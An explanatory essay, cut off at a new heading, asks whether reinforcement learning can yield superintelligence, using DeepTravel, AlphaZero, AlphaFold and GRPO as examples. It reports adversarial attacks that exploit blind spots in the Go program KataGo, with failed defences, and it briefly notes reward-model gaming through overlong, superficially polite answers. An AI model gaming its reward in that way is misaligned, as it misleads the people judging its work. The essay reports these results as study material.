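# Can reinforcement learning from feedback produce a superintelligent agent in the real world?

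## What is the question, and what must one know to follow it?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and an algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. RL has produced programs that play chess and Go better than any human. AI companies now also use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to solve mathematical problems, write software and operate other programs. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning in the open world. People disagree about whether RL could produce one, and much of the disagreement is about where the scores would come from.

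The dispute reached a wide audience with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. A reader can take that warning seriously and still doubt that current techniques can produce a superintelligence.

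### The argument from missing feedback

Chess suits machine learning because a program can play itself millions of times, and the rules settle who won. Real-world goals are different. A real-world goal, in the sense used here, has no fixed set of legal moves, and its outcome depends on other people and on physical events. Making a new company profitable is one example. A chess program will never try to bribe the arbiter, however strong it becomes, because bribery is not among its moves, whereas the founder of a company has no list of moves to begin with. From this difference a sceptic can build the following argument:

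1. Present methods make a system good at an activity only if training supplies a great many scored examples of that activity.
2. No large enough record exists of plans for real-world goals and of how they turned out.
3. Real experiments cannot fill the gap, because each one takes weeks or years, costs money and yields a single result.
4. Simulated experiments cannot fill it either. A simulator that scored plans correctly would have to predict how people and physical events respond to them, and that is most of the ability that training was supposed to create.
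5. So present methods will not produce a system that plans well for real-world goals, and therefore will not produce a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general worry on their book's website, in *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* Their first answer is "It isn't clear," but they add, "The field is good at overcoming obstacles." Computers could barely tell a cat from a car until AlexNet, an image-recognition network, in 2012. They could not beat the best Go players until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and chatbots were crude until GPT-3 in 2020. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the field may need further insights on the scale of those behind these advances.

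This record is a reason not to infer a permanent limit from a current failure, but it does not answer the argument above. AlexNet learned from labelled photographs, AlphaGo from games with a winner, and GPT-3 from an enormous amount of text. In each case the researchers had plenty of what the sceptic says is missing for real-world goals. To judge whether it is missing, one has to know how training uses feedback.

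### How an agent learns to book a journey

An agent here is a language model that can use tools. A user might ask it to arrange three days in Beijing for someone flying from Shanghai. In *DeepTravel*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent for the business-travel app of the Chinese company DiDi. The agent could look up flights, trains, hotels and sights, plan routes and search the web.

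The *policy* is the trained system, viewed as a rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed. Here the observations are the traveller's request and every tool response so far, and the action is either another tool call or the finished itinerary. An *episode* is one attempt, from the request to the final score. Ning and colleagues capped it at eight turns. The *reward* is the number that scores the attempt. It was 1 if the itinerary was feasible in time and space and agreed with every tool response, and 0 otherwise. Because a trip has no single correct answer for a program to look up, a second language model scored each attempt using criteria that people had written.

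Training has several stages. In the first, *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* why this can teach more than style. Their example is a medical report on a patient with sudden confusion and tremors, cut off just before the patient's blood ammonia level. The doctor only had to write down the measurement, but a model that predicts it well must have learned something about the illness.

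Ning and colleagues started from Qwen3-32B, a model that had already gone through this stage. They next used *supervised learning*, in which the system copies correct examples. They gave the model about 1,000 worked episodes from a larger model and adjusted its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it more likely to reproduce them. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who trained travel-planning models at LinkedIn, write in *Planner-R1* that imitation becomes brittle when the situation differs from the demonstrations or the demonstrations are poor.

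RL began only after this, with roughly 500 requests and eight attempts at each. The algorithm weights each attempt by taking its reward, subtracting the average for all eight attempts at that request, and dividing by their standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update then makes the steps in successful attempts more probable and the steps in failed ones less probable. If all eight fail, the differences are zero and the agent learns nothing from that request, so the team stored such requests and retried them once the policy had improved. Human graders passed 38% of the itineraries from the unmodified Qwen3-32B, 66% after imitation and 82% after RL.

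Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the general aim of such training as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ for a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tasks and over the chance events in each attempt. For the booking agent every reward before the last is zero, so with $\gamma = 1$ the whole expression comes down to the probability of an acceptable itinerary.

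The symbol $T$ is the *horizon*, which is how long an episode lasts before anyone knows its outcome. When companies first trained chatbots on human preferences, the horizon was a single step because the episode ended with the model's first response (*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025). Agent episodes are much longer. According to Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), they typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns and often run to 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

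Long episodes make it hard to work out which of many actions caused the outcome, a problem called *credit assignment*. Suppose the agent searches for hotels on the wrong date at turn 3 but does everything else correctly. The itinerary scores 0, and the simplest methods then make every step less probable, including the correct ones. Zhang calls credit assignment the core bottleneck of the field.

Giving partial credit can help a model learn. Zhu and colleagues compared a reward given only for complete success with one that also counted the share of constraints a plan satisfied. Training of their smaller model collapsed in all five runs with the first reward, but with partial credit its success rate rose from zero before training to 39.9%. Their larger model learned under either reward. Partial credit requires designers to list the components of a good plan in advance, which is easy for a trip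 but much harder for a company.

Even the booking agent was trained with a reward that judged written itineraries, without anyone taking the trips. When Ning and colleagues trained it against live travel services, the services' answers were unstable and the reward showed no clear improvement, so they used stored copies of the responses instead. The resulting agent still worked for real customers. In a three-month test inside the app, human annotators passed 82.58% of its itineraries.

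### Evidence on the premises

The claim that training needs a great many scored examples looks weaker now. Zhu and colleagues trained their models on 180 requests, and the larger model went from passing 0.6% of the test requests to 56.9%. GPT-5, without this training, passed 21.2%. After pretraining, a small number of distinct tasks can therefore be enough. But a program could check every constraint in those tasks, so the result provides little evidence about goals that nobody can score. The claim also assumes that the examples must come from the activity being learned. If skill carries over from tasks with good feedback to tasks without it, the argument fails at its first step. On other planning and tool-use tests, their models mostly kept or exceeded their earlier level. This is encouraging, but it falls far short of showing that skill at booking trips can carry over to running a company.

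Company histories, memoirs of campaigns and court files describe plans, their results and often the reasons for failure. Their existence counts against the claim that there is no adequate record of plans, and pretraining draws on text of this kind. A system that learns from human records may also surpass the people who wrote them. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a model that must predict the planetary positions in the astronomer Tycho Brahe's journal. Training would favour any part of the model that captured the laws of planetary motion, which Brahe never found. Yudkowsky and Soares add in a note that real models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics, so good prediction does not guarantee that a model has found the law. Records of plans are also incomplete, because most plans leave no written trace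 and no archive shows what a different plan would have achieved.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* concedes that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for experimental results. It then lists ways to wait less: extracting more from existing data, finding quicker tests, and running many rough tests in parallel. These are good answers about what a superintelligence could do once it existed, but they are weaker as answers to the sceptic, who asks how training would produce one.

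A better answer is to learn from agents already in use. Every trip that DiDi's agent plans for a customer is a small experiment that someone else pays for, and DiDi's staff label the failures and can use them in the next round of training. This works when results arrive within days, but a business plan that takes two years to succeed or fail still gives only one result in two years.

A system can learn to predict before it can plan, because predictions can be scored separately from plans. This counts against the charge of circularity in the premise about simulation, which is the sharpest premise. If a forecaster gives probability $p$ to what then happens, the score is $\log p$, and honest probabilities score highest on average. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also on the book's site, explains that prediction is unusually easy to train because every forecast can be checked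 against what happens, without anyone having to define a good plan.

There is evidence that language models have become good at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, compared them in 2026 with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that the human forecasts were two years old and that the models had answered different questions. People and AI systems competed directly in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions. Humans took the first two places and an AI came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck, but the gap between the best humans and the best AI is small.

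However, real outcomes are a noisy way to score forecasts. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, and a good forecast then gets a bad score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models learned better from prices on busy prediction markets, where people bet on events, than from the final outcomes. Those prices are less noisy, but they are human judgements, so a model that learns from them again depends on what people already know. Good forecasting is also only a partial solution because a planner needs to know what *would* happen if it acted in a certain way, which forecasting tournaments rarely test.

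### Possible, reachable, dangerous

People often run three claims together: that a superintelligence is possible, that training from feedback can produce one, and that it would be dangerous.

The sceptic's argument does not show that superintelligence is impossible. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that it is possible because transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and because computers spent little or no time at the level of top professionals in board games and protein structure prediction before passing it. Someone could accept all of this and still expect superintelligence to need a method that nobody has invented. Under the definition in the EA Forum's entry on superintelligence, a system must perform vastly better than any human across all relevant domains, which a chess program does not come close to doing. The system can be superior in speed or through collective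 work as well as in quality of thought.

Superintelligence could be possible in principle even if feedback training can't produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system can in principle surpass its human teachers, but they call it "a separate question" whether modern architectures, training processes and data are enough. Timing is a further question. The philosopher Dan Williams observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the usual claims about superintelligence each combine a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Someone can think that RL leads towards superintelligence and still expect it to take decades.

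The claim that such an agent would be dangerous needs further premises. MIRI argues that a system able to finish long, difficult tasks will pursue its goals persistently, and that present training cannot reliably determine what those goals are. The book's account of intelligence as prediction plus steering suggests why. Good predictors converge on the same answers because they face the same reality, but two equally skilled planners can pursue opposite goals. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an essay in the magazine *Reason*, objects that this definition assumes the conclusion. It argues that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that steering also requires feedback, memory, actuators and persistent goals.

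The objection to the definition is fair, but it is less reassuring about the systems that companies build, because developers add those parts on purpose. DiDi's booking agent already has feedback, tools, and a memory of what it has done so far in the task, though nothing in its training rewards pursuing a goal after the booking is finished. A system could also do great harm without being superintelligent if it planned well in a single field, such as breaking into computers, even if it were mediocre at everything else.

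## Why did training succeed at games and protein folding?

MIRI cites the success of computers at board games and protein structure prediction as evidence that superintelligence is possible. Google's AI company DeepMind built the best-known system in each field. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures by training on examples that laboratories had spent decades collecting. Only AlphaZero used reinforcement learning, so the two successes affect the sceptic's argument differently.

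### How AlphaZero learns

The first network in AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, learned to imitate strong human players from about 29 million positions in their games, according to the university lecture notes *AlphaGo*. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, starting from random play. AlphaZero is a more general version of the same method.

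The system is built around a neural network that takes a board position $s$ and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$, together with a value $v$. The value estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

The program does not simply play the move that the network rates highest. It first explores possible continuations with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. During training AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. A simulation starts from the current position and follows, at every step, the move with the highest value of

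$$Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ counts how often simulations have tried it, and $k$ sets the amount of exploration. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for all the moves that led there.

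Search improves on the network's proposal because the consequences of a move are often easier to judge than the move itself. A capture can look good until a simulation reaches a position where the opponent has taken the queen. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 20%, but simulations that start with B keep reaching better positions. After 800 simulations, the search might have tried B 600 times and A 120 times. The program turns these counts into new probabilities $\pi$, here 75% for B and 15% for A, and uses them to pick its move.

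When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program labels every position in the game with this result, seen from the side of the player to move, and with the search probabilities $\pi$ for that position. It then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

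The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network's value was 0.2 and the player won, the term equals 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search, so the network learns to propose immediately the moves that previously took 800 simulations to find. The last term keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides the search in the next games, which makes the search stronger and gives the network a better target.

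Search also eases credit assignment, the problem of working out which moves led to the result. The original AlphaGo's self-play training reinforced every move in a won game equally, whether the move was good or bad. In AlphaZero, the training target for each move comes from a search of that position, regardless of who won the game. AlphaZero's prediction of the winner is still trained on noisy labels, because a player can lose from an excellent position through a later blunder, but these errors average out over millions of games.

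AlphaZero trained on a very large number of games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives the figures.

| Training run | Games of self-play | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
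| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours |

The later journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), gives the same training times for chess and shogi but 13 days for Go. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 specialised chips, at a rate of about 1,360 games per second in chess.

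After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. DeepMind also trained a network like AlphaGo Zero's on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero played better than it within 24 hours of training. So AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its scored games against itself, and it didn't need human examples.

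*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. The generality is in the training procedure. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go, so the results are not evidence that skill at one task carries over to another.

Both programs also had perfect knowledge of the rules, which they used to generate training games and to look ahead when choosing a move. The final AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it looked ahead, while its network alone had a rating of 3,055. A 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. A company founder has no exact way to look ahead like this, so even a good network for business decisions would lack much of what made AlphaGo Zero strong.

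### AlphaFold learned from an archive

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. It takes no actions and has no opponent. Jumper, Evans and colleagues trained it mainly by supervised learning on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures (*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021).

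When AlphaFold was developed, laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 unique proteins, each of which took months to years of work. At six months each, that comes to 50,000 years of labour. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) describes AlphaFold as built on decades of experimental work and on earlier statistical methods.

AlphaFold had only a hundred thousand examples to learn from, compared with 44 million games of chess, but each example provided more information. A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, whereas a known protein structure can be used to measure the error in each part of a prediction. AlphaFold also receives the sequences of related proteins. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as proteins evolve, so these sequences contain clues about the protein's shape. Accuracy fell substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences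 were available. Jumper and colleagues built geometric and physical constraints into the network, which helped it learn from limited data.

The team then used a first model to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, and trained the final model on a mixture of 75% predicted and 25% experimental examples. This improved accuracy considerably, though training on the experimental structures alone already gave good results. The predicted examples still depended on laboratory work, because the first model had learned from structures determined in laboratories.

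AlphaFold's main test was CASP14 in 2020, a competition round in which teams predicted protein structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published. Its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), against 2.8 for the next best method. In most cases its accuracy was competitive with experiment. AlphaFold is superhuman mainly in speed, since it often needs only minutes to predict a structure that takes a laboratory months to determine.

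AlphaFold is a problem for the sceptic's third premise, that real experiments are too slow and costly to fill the gap. Experiments on protein structures were slow and costly too, but many laboratories worked in parallel for decades and put their results in one archive. The archive did not have to be complete. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and that AlphaFold could extend that coverage to almost all of them.

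The comparison with business plans has limits. The physics of folding hasn't changed in forty years, and proteins don't change shape because someone has predicted their structure. A business plan that worked in 1995, however, may fail now because everyone has copied it. A known protein structure also gives AlphaFold the correct answer for that protein, whereas a company's history doesn't show how a different plan would have done.

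### The conditions behind these successes

AlphaZero relied on at least five conditions. The table gives a rough judgement of how far they hold elsewhere.

| Condition | Chess and Go | Protein folding | Software | Running a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules that let a program compute the result of any action | Yes | No, simulating the physics is too hard | Mostly, because a computer can run the code | No |
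| Free resets | Yes | Not needed, because training can reuse every example | Mostly, on a copy of the system | No |
| Cheap and correct score | Yes | Correct, and cheap once the laboratory work is done | Partly, because tests are cheap but miss some faults | No, because profit comes late and depends partly on luck |
| Short episodes | Yes, about a minute or less in training | Yes, a single prediction | Sometimes, from minutes to days | No, often years |
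| Opponent that improves in step | Yes | No, and not needed | Only if developers keep supplying harder tasks | No, rivals improve but do not match the learner's level |

In self-play the two sides are equally strong, so every game that is not a draw has a winner to learn from, and the difficulty rises automatically as the player improves. By contrast, the travel agent in DiDi's app learned nothing from a request when all eight of its attempts failed. A beginner at chess would have the same trouble against a grandmaster.

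Fast, inexpensive scoring matters because outcomes are noisy. Suppose one plan succeeds 35% of the time and another 30%. A standard statistical test needs roughly 1,400 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AlphaZero's machines finished that many chess games in about two seconds, but nobody could run that many trials with new companies. Being able to start over without loss matters even more when failure does damage. The lecture notes *AlphaGo* give the example of a surgical robot, which nobody would want learning from scratch by trial and error.

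AlphaFold succeeded without several of these conditions, including an exact simulator and an opponent. Like AlphaZero, it had a very large supply of correct answers to the question it was learning. Robots trained in simulation also do without exact rules, since their simulators are only approximate. The table is therefore not a list of requirements, and the many noes in the column for a company-running system don't prove that such a system is impossible. But they do mean that neither the success at games nor the success at protein folding is a precedent for it. Software is much closer to the games, which helps explain why it became one of the main subjects of RL on language models.

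### Superhuman Go programs have blind spots

Go meets all five conditions, so it is a good test of how reliable the resulting skill is. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat KataGo.

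Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's weights and had the adversary play against it many times. The adversary could also query KataGo's network while searching, which let it anticipate KataGo's replies. Self-play automatically provides an opponent of similar strength, but here the team had to arrange that by hand. A network with random weights would lose nearly every game against full-strength KataGo, so they started the adversary against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as its results improved.

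The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, but it won on a technicality. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked such passes and trained a new adversary. This one won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, which they estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At ten million simulations per move, the new adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

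The second adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game and often falls sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays badly and loses even to amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

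Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and none of them held.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first, starting a small share of the self-play games from positions typical of the ring attack. The retrained program coped with the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues trained the attack further, and it won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 simulations per move. The same attack won only 27% when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. A later ring attack won 56% at that higher setting against the May 2024 version, which had trained on still more examples. The team also found an attack that uses no ring and leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. That attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations per move.

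For the second defence, the team alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 simulations. A newly trained attacker, which had used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had made attacks harder.

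The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adapted attacker still won 78% of games at 65,536 simulations, which suggests that the old design had not caused the blind spot.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that punishes its mistake, because its copies overlook the mistake too. If that is right, the matched opponent that makes self-play efficient also limits what the program learns. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed KataGo's exploitability among the imperfections of programs trained this way. It also mentions that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often mishandled ladders,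 a pattern that beginners learn.

KataGo is far stronger than any professional who plays ordinary Go. Still, the title of one forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, is true if "superhuman" means that no human can reliably win. Superhuman average play means excellent results against the kinds of opponents and positions common in training and testing, which guarantees little against an opponent who searches for weaknesses.

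This partly supports the sceptic. Even with ideal feedback and an enormous number of games, training left KataGo unable to judge a pattern that amateurs easily learn to handle. A planner in the open world would have worse feedback and would face people motivated to find its mistakes. But it would be unwise to rely on such mistakes for protection. KataGo had been in public use for years before anyone reported this one, and finding it took a frozen copy of the program and a great deal of computing power. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack required few resources. They suggest updating the defender while an attacker is still learning, and a system that kept learning like this during use would be harder to exploit than the frozen KataGo.

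## How does feedback train a language model to act?

AlphaZero could start from random weights because even a game between two very weak players can end in a win, which AlphaZero can learn from. When a language model is trained to repair faulty code, a repair that fails the tests earns zero reward. A model with random weights would fail practically every time, so it would have almost nothing to learn from.

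### What pretraining contributes

A language model writes by picking one token after another from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a model picking at random would produce one particular 50-token program about once in $10^{255}$ attempts. Many different programs might pass the tests, but far too few for random picking to find one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) describes this enormous choice of actions as one of two main differences between RL on language models and RL on games such as Go. The other is pretraining, which makes the model's attempts resemble things that people write. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) points out that a pretrained model already encodes, for example, whether a proof or program is at least syntactically valid. Even if such a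 model repairs the program correctly only once in 50 attempts, RL has successes to reinforce.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how much pretraining a model needs before RL can improve it. They pretrained a small model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained the copies with RL on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. A copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens went from about 2% to about 18% correct on GSM8K, a standard test of such problems. Some runs from these early copies did not improve, and the 18% figure excludes them.

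RL helped less on harder competition problems. In this experiment, the gain from RL depended more on pretraining data than on model size. A model four times as large was more accurate before RL but gained no more from it, while adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining made the gain much larger.

Pretraining also limits exploration, a constraint AlphaZero didn't have because it learned without human games. As Yue and colleagues explain, nearly all of a model's attempts stay close to text that it already finds likely. Attempts that stray further are mostly nonsense, so they score zero and become even less likely.

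### From a score to a change in the weights

Write $q$ for a task, $a$ for an attempt at it, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid q)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ makes that attempt. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change the weights so that the average reward $J$ increases. Yang and colleagues write it as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}(q,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)\right].$$

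In words, the model attempts the task several times, and for each attempt the algorithm calculates a small change to the weights that would make that attempt more probable. It multiplies the change by $\hat{A}$, the *advantage*, which is positive if the attempt did better than a baseline and negative if it did worse. A negative advantage reverses the change, making the attempt less probable. The formula doesn't include a correct solution, so developers need a way to score attempts but don't need to know how to do the task themselves.

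The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network is often about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which does without the second network. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

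$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

This rule produces the booking agent's weights of +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure when two attempts in eight succeed. Successes get more weight when they are rarer, so if only one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38.

The effect of the update is easiest to see when one decision determines the outcome. Suppose a model has to fix a bug. It has a 25% chance of reproducing the error first, in which case it always succeeds. Otherwise it edits the code immediately and always fails. The model computes these probabilities from a numerical score for each option. With the advantages from the booking example, a policy-gradient step of size one raises the score for reproducing the error first by 0.433 and lowers the score for editing immediately by the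 same amount. This increases the probability of reproducing the error first from 25% to 44%. Real training takes far smaller steps and therefore needs many rounds.

Basic GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it does little to solve credit assignment. It still separates useful steps from useless ones, but slowly. If a pointless detour is equally common in successful and failed attempts, the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely cancel out over many groups.

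Two additions keep the model from changing too much at once. The first is a limit on the ratio between an output's current probability and its probability when the model produced it. Training usually takes several steps with the same batch of attempts, and the algorithm stops pushing the probability further once the ratio passes the limit. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA reports limits of 1.4 for outputs that training was making more probable and 0.8 for those it was making less probable. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. NVIDIA replaced the reference copy with a newer one from time to time, because otherwise the penalty came to dominate and progress slowed.

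A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, as happened with some booking requests, but larger groups are less likely to fail completely. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight contains a success less than 1% of the time, while a group of 512 contains one about 40% of the time. Larger groups can therefore help the model learn harder tasks, but in this example the larger group requires 64 times as many attempts.

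### Human preferences and checkable answers

The algorithm accepts any number as a reward. In training on human preferences, people judge the model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. A reward model can score a poem or a business plan, but its scores only approximate what people want. NVIDIA gives the example of models that earn high scores with superficially polite or needlessly long answers.

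A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares a final answer with the known one, runs software tests or checks a formal proof. In NVIDIA's programming tasks, the reward was the fraction of tests that the code passed, or zero if the code failed to compile. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes hybrids in which a program runs the tests and a learned judge then assesses style or safety.

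The Chinese company DeepSeek used both kinds of reward to build R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It first built an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to a pretrained model. The rewards came from fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage to prevent reward hacking. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps without being programmed to.

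R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer procedure for the final R1. DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then applied RL. The model then generated many solutions, and DeepSeek used the good ones, along with other material, for another round of supervised learning. A second stage of RL added rewards based on human preferences.

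Because DeepSeek published this recipe, we can attribute R1-Zero's gain to RL with some confidence. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied RL directly to Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion weights, and raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. We can attribute that gain to RL with similar confidence. When a developer keeps its recipe secret, an impressive result in mathematics or computer science shows what the whole system can do, but not how much came from RL, pretraining, or the computing power spent searching for an answer.

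### Does RL create ability or make it reliable?

The recipe is public, but the source of the gain is still open to dispute. R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the problems before RL, so RL may only have made it succeed more often at what it could already do. To test this, researchers give the original model many attempts at each problem and measure *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

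Yue and colleagues compared models in this way before and after RL, on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The models with RL did better when $k$ was small, but the original models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. The table shows one run, in which the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those and 821 others.

| Stage | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
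|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL can quadruple a model's average accuracy and still leave it solving fewer problems when it gets 256 attempts at each. Suppose a test has two problems, and the model has a 20% chance of solving the first on any attempt and a 1% chance of solving the second. Its average accuracy is 10.5%, and in 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second. If RL changes the probabilities to 90% and 0.1%, average accuracy rises to 45%, but the chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts drops to 23%. This happens because RL has trained the model to favor an approach that usually works and almost never try the one that the harder problem needs.

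The table also shows that most of the later progress was specific to the training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on those problems and by 3 on the others.

A model has many chances to guess the right answer in 256 attempts, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the GSM8K problems that the original model solved least often. At least one attempt contained valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. The curves looked much the same in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by luck. On a sample of 51 programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the model with RL solved 20, only one of which the original had missed.

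### Longer training and more attempts

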